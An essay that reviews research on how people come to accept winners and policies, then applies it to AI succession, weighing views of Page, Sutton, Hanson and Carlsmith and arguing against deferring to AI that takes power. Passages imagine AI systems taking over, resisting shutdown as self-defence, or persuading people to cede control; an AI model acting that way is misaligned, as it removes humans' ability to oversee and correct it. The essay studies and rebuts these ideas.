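Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, in a shopping mall and on the Stanford campus in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each person read a forecast from a fictitious group of experts. The five versions ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore, through a tie, to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable each man's presidency would be for them.

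Republicans rated both Bush and Gore higher when that candidate seemed more likely to win. Democrats rated Gore lower as his chances fell. They also seemed to warm to Bush as his chances rose, but that shift fell just short of statistical significance. People without a party showed no such shift for either candidate, perhaps because they cared less who won. The forecasts mattered much less than party did. Judging from the published statistics, party explained about sixteen times as much of the variation in ratings of Bush as the forecasts did.

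A forecast also shows people what other voters want, which could be a sensible reason to reconsider a candidate. So in another experiment, the researchers had 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees. Students rated a very large change, whether a rise or a cut, as more desirable when it was more likely. Likelihood made no difference to their ratings of very small changes. This design removes the influence of other people's preferences, but a student could still infer that a university expecting a steep rise must need the money.

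The election study is suggestive at best, because its 83 Republicans were divided among five forecasts, with about 17 people per forecast. Spiegeloog's *Shall we do it Again?* (2024) describes a project that repeated 100 psychology studies and reproduced the original effect in only 39 of them. Kay and colleagues also relied partly on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. A classic test of the theory has people argue against their own opinion. After an attempt to replicate such an experiment found no effect, Sleegers et al. (2024) concluded in *When replication fails* that there were substantial concerns about the method's reliability. That failure doesn't refute the election study, because its participants didn't have to do anything they would later need to justify.

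### When the outcome arrives

Kay and colleagues tested what people think of an outcome they expect. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin reports three field studies on whether opinions shift again when the outcome happens.

In one study, Laurin surveyed San Franciscans shortly before and shortly after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, those surveyed afterwards viewed the ban more favorably, seeing it as less of an inconvenience and less of a threat to people's freedoms. But different people answered each survey, and their opinions may have differed anyway.

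The study of 248 smokers in Ontario surveyed the same people twice. In the first survey, when the province was about to ban smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, they estimated how much of their smoking they did there. Those who took the second survey just before the ban gave much the same estimate, while those who took it just after said they had smoked there less than they had first reported. The ban's effectiveness can't explain this change, since a ban doesn't alter how much someone smoked the month before. But the people surveyed after the ban may have been reluctant to admit to a habit that was now illegal.

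Laurin also surveyed 621 Americans in December 2016, again in the week before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, and again within three days after it. Laurin had registered the study plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result later. Attitudes to Trump's presidency became more favourable once he took office. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that this was true even of people who had wanted another president or thought he performed badly at the inauguration. It was also true whether or not people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him.

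Researchers cannot randomly assign a presidential inauguration, so some other event that week could have moved opinion. Three days is also a short time, and such a rise can fade quickly. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown*, a study of New Zealand in 2020, found that voters for the opposition National party became more satisfied with the Labour government as soon as it announced a lockdown, but returned to their earlier level after about sixty days. The comparison is loose because these voters were rallying in a crisis, not accepting the winner of a contest.

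Larger and newer studies support the general pattern for policies. *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo and colleagues, 2025) combines survey data on 49,674 people with six preregistered experiments on 4,629 more. People resisted planned policies more than policies already in force. Becker (2025), in a statement from the Technical University of Munich, reports that this difference did not depend on people's attitude to the issue itself, such as vaccination.

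But Granulo and colleagues explain the pattern differently from Laurin, who thinks people talk themselves into liking what they are stuck with. They think people dwell on what they personally stand to lose before a change, and worry about it less afterward. If they are right, the earlier opinion may be the distorted one, and people may see the policy more fairly after it starts. A rise in approval then needn't be a sign of self-deception.

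People may also take the mere existence of a thing as a sign that it is good. Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall tested this in five studies, reported in *The Existence Bias* (2009). Participants rated an existing arrangement above an alternative, and they found a shape more attractive when the researchers described it as more common. People don't have to live with a shape as they do with a president, so a need for consolation probably doesn't explain this preference. The preference may be partly reasonable, since a dish that many people eat is probably safe. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) concludes that the effect depends on how strongly people resist change, and reports that Americans who identified as more Republican were the ones who favoured a long-standing practice.

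Partisans don't always come to accept a winner they opposed. PsyPost's *Cognitive dissonance might help explain why Republicans lost faith* (2022) describes surveys taken before and after the media declared Joe Biden the winner of the 2020 US election. Republicans became less confident that officials had counted the votes as intended, and Democrats became more confident. Republicans also reported more negative emotions.

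An earlier paper by Laurin and colleagues, *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suggests one reason. People viewed a restriction on their freedom more favourably than a comparison group did if they read that it was certain to take effect, and less favourably if they read that it was not certain. Trump kept disputing the 2020 result, so many of his supporters may not have thought the contest was over. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments were about restrictions, not elections.

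### A fair procedure or a welcome result?

The Republicans in 2020 judged the count by its result. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) measured how common this is. Many researchers had believed that people will accept decisions they dislike if the procedure is fair. The paper reports 27 experiments that varied both how a decision was made and whether each person got the result they wanted.

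Eighteen of the experiments used invented cases, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes real money, about $290 on average, which each class had to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. The class might decide by a direct vote, for example, or leave the decision to experts or representatives. Afterwards the students said how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

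Getting the preferred result affected acceptance much more than the procedure did. The researchers then repeated the test with 1,001 Swedish adults, asking about a local ban on begging, which was controversial at the time. Getting the preferred result raised acceptance by 0.416 on a scale from 0 to 1. Holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to the local council raised it by 0.024, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

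People did care about fairness, but the result influenced what they thought was fair. The referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.123, and a welcome result raised it by 0.258. Each full step in perceived fairness went with a rise of 0.467 in acceptance. The total effects on acceptance were therefore:

- referendum: (0.123 × 0.467) − 0.034 ≈ 0.02
- welcome result: (0.258 × 0.467) + 0.295 ≈ 0.42

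The last number in each line is the effect that did not pass through perceived fairness.

This is the firmest finding here because it appeared in almost every experiment, but all the participants were in Sweden and most were at secondary school. The researchers also assumed that perceived fairness leads to acceptance, though acceptance may also increase perceived fairness. They acknowledge that fair procedures may build trust in a government over many years, which a single decision can't reveal.

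Most of the experiments also compared one respectable procedure with another. In the one that came closest to testing cheating, the person running a class vote sometimes made students vote again to help the losing side. An unbiased vote raised acceptance by 0.135, more than any other change the researchers made within a single type of procedure, but a welcome result raised it more, by 0.249.

In a survey experiment and a case study, Esaiasson found that politicians made a decision more acceptable by listening to people and explaining it, provided people believed that the politicians had paid attention to them. People who lost were reluctant to believe this.

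### Williams on acceptance that power produces

If people warm to a winner because the winner won, their approval is weak evidence that the winner deserved to win. As with the victories of Chinese rebels, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely it is when the winner is good. If approval rises in the first month under 80 per cent of good governments and 75 per cent of bad ones, someone who was 50 per cent sure that a government is good should be just under 52 per cent sure after seeing a rise. The forecasts in 2000 had no connection with which man would make the better president, because the researchers had invented them, yet Republicans liked each candidate more when the forecasts put him ahead.

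The philosopher Bernard Williams reached a related conclusion without experiments, in an essay from *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that Goodin and Pettit reprint in *Contemporary Political Philosophy*. He says the first political question is how to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions for cooperation. He argues that a state must answer this question to be legitimate, but that answering it isn't enough, because a state can protect people from one another and then terrorise them itself.

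Williams therefore adds a "basic legitimation demand". A ruler who coerces people and also tells them they would be wrong to fight back is claiming more than power over them, and owes them a justification. The justification can't be just "an account of successful domination", because Williams takes it as an axiom that might does not imply right. Munir's ruling on the coup in Pakistan fails this test because the only reason he gave was that the coup had succeeded.

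Williams contrasts this with ancient Sparta, whose officials in at least one period declared war on the enslaved Helots each time they took office. Sparta claimed no authority over the Helots, so their revolts were consistent with its own view of them as enemies. This seems to let any conqueror avoid the demand for legitimation by calling the people he rules enemies. Hall, in *Bernard Williams and the Basic Legitimation Demand*, accepts that the demand covers only people whom the state claims as its subjects. But a conqueror who does this cannot complain when those people fight back, and Williams thought that slavery like the Helots' violates rights in any case.

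Williams's "critical theory principle" limits when a ruler can answer the demand by pointing out that his subjects accept his justification. Their acceptance doesn't count if the power that needs justifying produced it. If the highlanders in the invented civil war teach a generation of children that the army saved the nation, those children's belief in the army's right to rule does nothing to establish that right.

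Williams thought the principle was sound but admitted that it is hard to say what counts as "produced by" power, and the experiments make it harder. Some San Franciscans apparently liked the bottle ban better because it was in force, though nobody had indoctrinated them. If that counts as produced by power, part of the support for every lasting government has to be discounted; if it doesn't, the principle applies only to things like propaganda and intimidation. Hall's wording, that acceptance fails when it is "purely" a result of power, favours the narrower reading.

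One way to apply the principle is to ask whether people would have approved just as readily if the other side had won. If so, their approval is no reason to favour this winner over the rival, even if nobody frightened or deceived them.

### Good reasons for coming round

People can also change their minds about a winner for good reasons. A president may turn out to be more honest than opponents feared. Someone who still thinks the wrong side won may accept the result to avoid more fighting, as the pharmacist did when she kept the curfew. Williams noted that a political decision "immediately announces" that the losing side has lost, not that it was wrong.

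Cushman (2019) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that people who act first and find reasons later may learn something useful, because habits and social norms can contain information that nobody has put into words. Cushman's argument is about people's own actions. It could perhaps extend to an old custom that many generations have tried out, but a general who has just taken the capital has no such record for people to learn from.

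Some designs separate these explanations better than others. Researchers can test whether new information explains the change by giving everyone the same facts about a winner before the result takes effect, then checking whether opinions still shift when it does. Laurin only asked people whether they had learned anything, and people are not always aware of what changed their minds. Asking about the past, as researchers did with the Ontario smokers, also helps because news about how a policy is working is irrelevant to the answer.

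To test whether people accept a winner out of a wish for peace, researchers need to ask separately whether people will obey and whether they think the winner is any good. A loser who wants to avoid a fight should agree to obey without changing their opinion of the winner. Esaiasson and colleagues' main question combined accepting and complying, so the answers could not show this pattern, although they also asked the 1,001 adults separately whether they would follow or oppose the decision.

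Changes in the law are harder to interpret. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* describes research in which bias against gay people was already falling before same-sex marriage became legal, and fell faster afterwards. People may have been rationalising the new law, or they may have met married gay couples for the first time and found that their fears were unfounded. Comparing regions before and after the law doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

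Experiments can measure forms of acceptance, such as whether people approve of a winner, obey them or think the count was fair. They can't show whether the winner is legitimate, because losers can accept a rigged election or reject a fair one.

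## AI systems that outcompete humans: should we defer to their values?

If AI systems took over from humans in deciding the future, humans might never get another chance to object, whereas a voter who has warmed to a president she once opposed can still vote against him next time. People call this transfer of control to AI succession, and those who welcome it are successionists. Some want AI systems to make the big decisions while humans go on living. Others would accept a world with no humans, provided the AI systems had experiences worth having.

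### Page and the charge of "specieism"

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes a long argument between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk. Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. He also thought life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times, Page accused Musk of being "specieist" for treating some forms of life as inferior just because they were made of silicon.

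In this account, Page predicts a good outcome and makes some value judgements, but he does not claim that whoever wins is right. Later retellings bring him closer to that claim. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay that sums up his view as "let the best minds win". "Best" is ambiguous, as "fittest" was for Huxley. If the best minds are the ones that win, they will win whether or not anyone lets them. If they are the wisest or kindest, somebody has to explain why wisdom or kindness would get them the most resources.

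Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a Business Insider report in which Musk answers the charge with "Well, yes, I am pro-human". He conceded more than he had to, because someone can believe that a silicon mind matters as much as a human one and still object to its killing people, just as someone who thinks foreigners matter equally can object to an invasion. The charge does apply to anyone who would ignore an AI system's suffering merely because it runs on chips.

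Over dinner that evening, according to Tegmark, Page called the question of whether machines would necessarily be conscious a red herring. This left a gap in his position, because if value depends on somebody having experiences, a galaxy full of digital minds that feel nothing would be worth no more than an empty one.

### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. Dwarkesh Patel, in the podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, asked him in September 2025 about his view that AI systems will succeed humans. Sutton gave a four-step argument:

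1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession is inevitable, either to AI systems or to humans whom AI has augmented. Patel agreed with all four steps.

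Sutton called the steps "clear and sure to happen". Someone slightly less sure might give each one a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. Succession would be likely, but there would still be about a one-in-three chance of avoiding it, which people could try to increase. The first step is the easiest to change because it describes a lack of agreement, and people sometimes reach agreements.

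The fourth step is also less certain than it looks. Clever people do not rule the world, partly because they don't see themselves as a group with common interests, and AI systems might not form a single side either. The comparison is limited, though, because clever people can't copy themselves a million times and they depend on everyone else for food and electricity.

Even if succession is certain, people still have to ask whether to welcome it. Sutton separated these questions, saying that succession could turn out well or badly before he encouraged people to think positively about it. He said that building intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities because people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds. He also took "the point of view of the universe" and described four great stages: dust, stars, planets that give rise to life, and now designed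 beings. He said that people and animals can copy themselves without understanding how they work, but people will understand the minds they design and so can improve them.

Understanding and design are attractive goals, but they aren't reasons to favour whichever AI system wins. Developers train today's large AI models on huge amounts of data and only partly understand the result. They can copy a model perfectly without fully understanding it, so by Sutton's own distinction it has as much in common with a child as with a designed machine. If a model that nobody understood took over, the succession would lack the understanding that made Sutton proud of it.

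### Future Nazis and the Russian who wanted change

Sutton thought it was up to people whether to see AI systems as their offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified because "they're not us". Patel answered that kinship would not be enough, because the Nazis were human too, and people who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would be very worried about handing them power.

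Sutton replied that most people have little influence on what happens. He said they don't decide who controls the atom bombs, and even as a citizen he often felt that nation states were out of control. He added that people's attitude to change depends on how good they think things are now. He thought things were "pretty bad", so he was open to change.

His first point may be true, but it does not answer Patel. The Melians could not stop the Athenian army, but they could still judge what it did. Most people's lack of influence also does not excuse the few who have some, including leading AI researchers like Sutton.

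Patel also answered the second point, by imagining someone in Russia in the 1900s who thinks the tsar is governing badly and the country needs change. Patel would want to know what kind of change before "signing on the dotted line". The Russians who wanted the tsar gone got a provisional government in March 1917 and a Bolshevik one about eight months later. Being dissatisfied with the tsar did not help them choose between the two. Similarly, Patel wanted to steer AI so that the change would be good for humans.

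Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but said they should recognise their limits and avoid a "feeling of entitlement", the idea that things should always go well for humans because they were here first. He asked how much control one species on one planet ought to have. He thought people should work towards local goals, such as looking after their families. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future turn out one's own way, because other people want different futures and this leads to conflict.

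This is close to the argument from humility, and it is right that arriving first does not entitle humans to a galaxy. But being cleverer doesn't entitle AI systems to one either, so if nobody is entitled to the future, Sutton's warning applies to the winner too. People who build a superintelligence are also shaping the future, and they are imposing their choice on everyone who would rather they didn't. Having only local goals doesn't avoid the problem, because a mother who wants her daughter to live to old age already wants something from whatever is running the world in eighty years.

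Patel then compared developing AI to raising children. He said parents shouldn't plan for a son to become president, but they can give him good values in case he does. Sutton asked whether there are values everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said parents can teach a child to be honest and to refuse harmful requests without first settling what true morality is.

Sutton replied that people should perhaps also want change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called a very important point. This gave him a standard that a winner could fail. AI systems that took power by force would not meet it, however intelligent they were, while systems that people had freely chosen might meet it.

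### Hanson: why fear AI more than our grandchildren?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that the fear of AI is a much older fear about our descendants. His 2012 comment on "Intelligence Explosion" answers two researchers, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who feared machines with greater abilities than humans and different values. Hanson replaced the words for machines in their warning with "descendants", and it still made sense.

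Hanson pointed out that humanity's power has long been growing at an increasing rate, and that values have changed faster whenever power grew faster. People therefore see more change in values within one lifetime than their ancestors did, and more of them live to see younger, more powerful generations whose values they dislike. He thought it mattered little whether those generations were "machines or biological meat".

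Hanson used the term "value totalitarians" for people who want to slow progress until they can fix the values of whatever comes next, comparing them to governments that give up economic growth to keep political control. Their plan would work only if every team building AI agreed to use approved values, or if the first team to succeed stopped all the others. Hanson was wary of the power this would require, but he admitted that the plan deserved consideration.

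Overcoming Bias' *On Evolved Values*, a post on Hanson's blog, takes the argument further. Evolution favours creatures that leave more descendants, and at present it works through a jumble of desires for things such as food, status and affection. A creature that simply knew it wanted more descendants could work out the best way to get them in any environment. So with enough further evolution, Hanson expects our descendants to value having descendants above all else, whether they are biological or artificial. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. The only escape he sees is for a strong world government to stop evolution, or slow it to a crawl, and he thinks the resulting civilisation might slowly rot. (He later added that there may be stable arrangements in which the creatures that reproduce most also serve other values, though these could be hard to maintain.)

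If human descendants would drift this far anyway, people who fear only artificial descendants need to explain the difference. Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, attributes the extra fear partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change, which grows because people don't know what future AI systems will be like.

Hanson asks people to judge their human and AI descendants by the same standard, which many probably don't do. His argument is stronger than Sutton's because it doesn't require anyone to admire the winner.

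### Carlsmith's reply

Joe Carlsmith, who worried about locust-like agents, took Hanson's charge of bias seriously. He divided the fear of AI into the claim that AI systems are more likely than future humans to kill people, seize property or overthrow governments, and the claim that they are more likely to create a future with nothing of value in it. If neither claim is true, Hanson is right that people are just favouring their own kind.

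Hanson expects AI systems to resemble humans because companies will design them for jobs humans do now, and he expects laws to restrain them as they restrain everyone else. Carlsmith found these claims under-argued. An accountant can do excellent work for a firm whose aims she despises, so an AI system that fits into an office need not share its colleagues' values. Laws work because the police and the courts are stronger than the people they restrain, and they might stop working if AI systems held most of the hard power.

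Carlsmith also argued that fearing someone different is not always prejudice. If Bob likes to murder people, it is reasonable to hold one's babies close when Bob gains power. He wrote that people should be careful, because they have often mistaken harmless differences for dangerous ones, but that tolerance has never required them to ignore the dangerous ones.

On the second part, he supposed that Hanson was right and that human values would drift so far that people today would find them horrifying, even after careful thought. He concluded that anyone who cares about the future would then have reason to try to influence human descendants as well as artificial ones. Hanson's argument gives them no reason to worry less about the artificial ones.

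Hanson's supporters can reply that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us. Carlsmith thought this was a poor test, because almost anyone is glad to have been created instead of someone with different values. Even beings who wanted to create as much suffering as possible would be glad. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad, after reflection, that they had not made us more like them. Perhaps Aristotle, who defended slavery, would have changed his mind if someone had explained why it was wrong. In that case, the abolition of slavery was progress by his own standards. But Hanson does not think that reason drives most changes in values. If he is right, the Greeks might have been horrified by us even after hearing our arguments, and their example gives us no reason to accept a future that would horrify us.

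The person who reposted Hanson's comment argued that calling a computer virus our "child" would not oblige anyone to treat it as one, so someone has to show that AI systems are like children in the ways that matter. The same person argued that developers who could build either a friendly AI system or an unfriendly one would not be brainwashing the friendly one by choosing to build it. Either choice would determine the system's values, and ignoring those values when choosing would not make the choice neutral.

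People can test themselves for the partiality that Hanson describes by imagining that power in a town passes to a younger generation, which could be the residents' grandchildren or AI systems. The new generation might look after the old residents or evict them. Someone who objects only to the evictions, whoever carries them out, is judging what the new generation does, while someone who would let the grandchildren evict the old residents but would not let AI systems look after them is partial to humans.

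Carlsmith did not think he had resolved the problem. He still felt uneasy about trying to control what future people will value, and he thought Hanson was right that the same unease applies to AI.

### If morality is real, relative or unknowable

Moral realists, relativists and sceptics can all say that nobody has a neutral standpoint, but none of their views gives people a reason to adopt the values of AI systems that outcompete them.

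If moral realism is true, a winner can be wrong about morality. Suppose that AI systems control the world in 2100 and think that human suffering does not matter. If it does matter, they are mistaken, no matter how many factories or how much computing power they have. Humans could also be mistaken.

A moral realist might still want to defer to a superintelligence as an expert, because it can find better chess moves than any human and perhaps it can also find moral truths that humans have missed. But people know that chess programs are good because the rules of chess settle who has won, and they can check a mathematical proof step by step. Nobody has a similar test for moral expertise. Gaining power is not such a test, since a gift for logistics might have been enough. A moral expert might also fail to do what it knows is right, just as a swindler may understand that fraud is wrong. If a superintelligence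 explained its moral reasons and people found them convincing, they would be accepting an argument that could have been just as good if the AI system had lost.

If moral relativism is true, it might be wrong by human standards for AI systems to push humans aside, but right by the AI systems' standards. Many people conclude that humans would therefore be wrong to impose their own standards. Bernard Williams called this kind of reasoning "vulgar relativism" in *Morality* (1972). Its first claim is that "right" can only mean "right for a given society". Its second is that people in one society are wrong to condemn or interfere with the values of another. But this "wrong" is supposed to hold for everybody, which the first claim rules out.

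A consistent relativist can say only that deferring to AI systems' values is right by some standards and wrong by others. If human standards require humans to protect their children, nothing outside those standards overrules that requirement. A relativist might add that a society's standards are whatever its dominant members believe, so AI systems that took over would set them. But humans still set the standards today, when people are deciding whether to hand over power.

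If moral scepticism is true, the claim that humans ought to accept the winner fails along with the claim that they ought to remain in control. A sceptic who thinks no moral claim is true can't believe in a duty to defer, and one who thinks nobody can know moral truths can't claim to know of such a duty. Both can still resist simply because they want their children to live. But the first can't truthfully tell the AI systems that taking over would be wrong, and the second can't claim to know that it would be.

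"Accept whatever prevails" is a rule about what people ought to do, so it is itself a value judgement, like the ones it is meant to replace. Someone who follows it must also judge which contest counts, because the AI system that grows fastest may not be the one that persuades the most people or solves the most problems.

One critic of successionism traces its appeal to the culture of San Francisco, where gleaming driverless cars and dysfunctional local government make it easy to see people as pathetic and machines as wonderful. This doesn't show that successionists are wrong. But if people should distrust their values because they are products of a time and place, a San Francisco engineer's willingness to defer to AI is as suspect as anyone's attachment to humanity.

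### What doubt recommends

People who doubt their own values have reason to think longer and to avoid steps they can't take back. Suppose that leaving humans in charge scores 0, that handing power to AI systems with better values scores +100, and that handing it to AI systems with worse ones scores −100. "Better" here means better by the values that people would hold after careful reflection. Someone who thinks that better and worse are equally likely expects an immediate handover to be worth:

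(0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 100) = 0

Instead, people could first give the AI systems a limited set of decisions that humans can reverse, and study what happens. Suppose that the trial costs 10 points in delay and gives the right verdict 80 per cent of the time, and that people hand over power only if the verdict is favourable. The expected value is then:

(0.5 × 0.8 × 100) − (0.5 × 0.2 × 100) − 10 = 20

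With these numbers, the trial is worth running if it gives the right verdict more than 60 per cent of the time. If it is no better than a coin toss, people lose 10 points and learn nothing.

Now suppose someone is already 90 per cent sure that the AI systems have better values. An immediate handover is worth (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 100), or 80. Following the verdict of the same trial is worth (0.9 × 0.8 × 100) − (0.1 × 0.2 × 100) − 10, or 60. In this example, the person who skips the trial already feels sure, so "who am I to judge?" is an odd reason for skipping it.

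The numbers are invented, and the loss from waiting may be more than 10 points. While we wait, people will die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. If AI systems can suffer, keeping them under human control could do them great harm, and humans might be slow to notice. Human control can also become impossible to reverse. A dictator who used AI to stay in power forever would limit the future as much as any AI in control could. Doubt about one's values is therefore a reason to oppose permanent tyranny as well as a hasty handover to AI.

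Some people might choose succession without any contest. In a 2026 online exchange about successionism, one reader imagined people who find a future AI system so compassionate and wise that they make it their heir instead of having children. The reader asked why someone who expects to hold this view in fifty years, without being tricked or addicted, should not adopt it now.

Someone who knew that good reasoning would lead them to a view would have some reason to adopt it early. But nobody can know today that future AI systems will persuade people honestly. Under Williams's critical theory principle, people's acceptance of a power doesn't help justify it if that power produced the acceptance. This would apply to an AI system that was talking people into giving it control. People who expect to find good reasons later can also wait until they have them, since they don't have to choose a successor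 fifty years early.

### Do humans also rely on might?

The same exchange included an objection to the critic of successionism, who had advised people to be territorial. The critic said people could have goals without justifying them, and could defend their part of the universe even if someone proved that another arrangement was better. A reader asked why AI systems shouldn't be territorial about the whole universe and take it. The reader argued that if humans can say only that they hold power now and want to keep it, they too are relying on might, which they have because they were here first.

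If humans claim control because they have it, then by Rousseau's argument they lose the claim when they lose control. Someone could answer that people may defend themselves against anyone who tries to kill them, whoever holds power. That is true, but an AI system with interests of its own might say the same when someone tries to switch it off. If the only principle is that each side may fight for itself, the stronger side will win and neither will have shown that it is entitled to rule.

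A non-circular defence has to give a reason that does not mention who is in charge. One way to check is to swap the parties. Suppose AI systems had ruled the Earth for a thousand years and humans had just become strong enough to overthrow them. Someone who says humans should take over in that case, and should stay in power in the real one, must explain what humans have that AI systems lack. "They are us" is an explanation, but it is the partiality that Hanson complained about.

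Other reasons not to defer to the winner apply whichever side wins. One is that people have lives they want to continue and want to make their own decisions, so it is wrong to kill them or rule them forever without their consent. This would hold if humans were the weaker party, and it would also protect AI systems if they had lives of their own in the relevant sense. A second reason is that a race between humans and AI systems, which most people never agreed to enter, would lack the features that give the winner of a fair election a claim to rule. Winning the race would therefore give neither side a right to rule.

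These reasons draw on human values, which an AI system might reject, but that doesn't make them circular. Any argument has to start from something, and a successionist who prizes intelligence or consciousness also starts from a value. The mistake is to think that holding power entitles someone to it. An argument can avoid this mistake and still fail to stop a stronger opponent who doesn't care, as the Melians found when Athens conquered them.

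The defence also covers less than some of its supporters would like. It gives people good grounds to refuse to be killed, dispossessed or permanently shut out of decisions about their own lives, but it does not show that humans should control every distant galaxy or that they may treat conscious AI systems however they please. Sutton's warning about entitlement is fair against anyone who claims it does.

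### What company leaders promised in late 2026

By late 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies had publicly supported keeping humans in control. Webindia123's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in an early November post that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. Under their proposal, the limits could loosen as safety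 methods improve and human abilities grow, but AI companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wants AI development to slow down, though he thinks stopping it is neither feasible nor desirable. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

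If the companies kept to an agreement like this, Sutton's first step would look less certain. But they are competitors with a great deal of money at stake, and Webindia123 notes that both kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace. Constantin points out that the OpenAI statement does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

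Altman and Brockman base their case for human control on individual agency and freedom, which are reasons that don't depend on who has power now. Those reasons apply to each person, but "people must remain in control" would still be true if a few executives controlled every superintelligent system and nobody else had a say. Altman himself has warned against concentrating the power of advanced AI in a small number of companies or countries.
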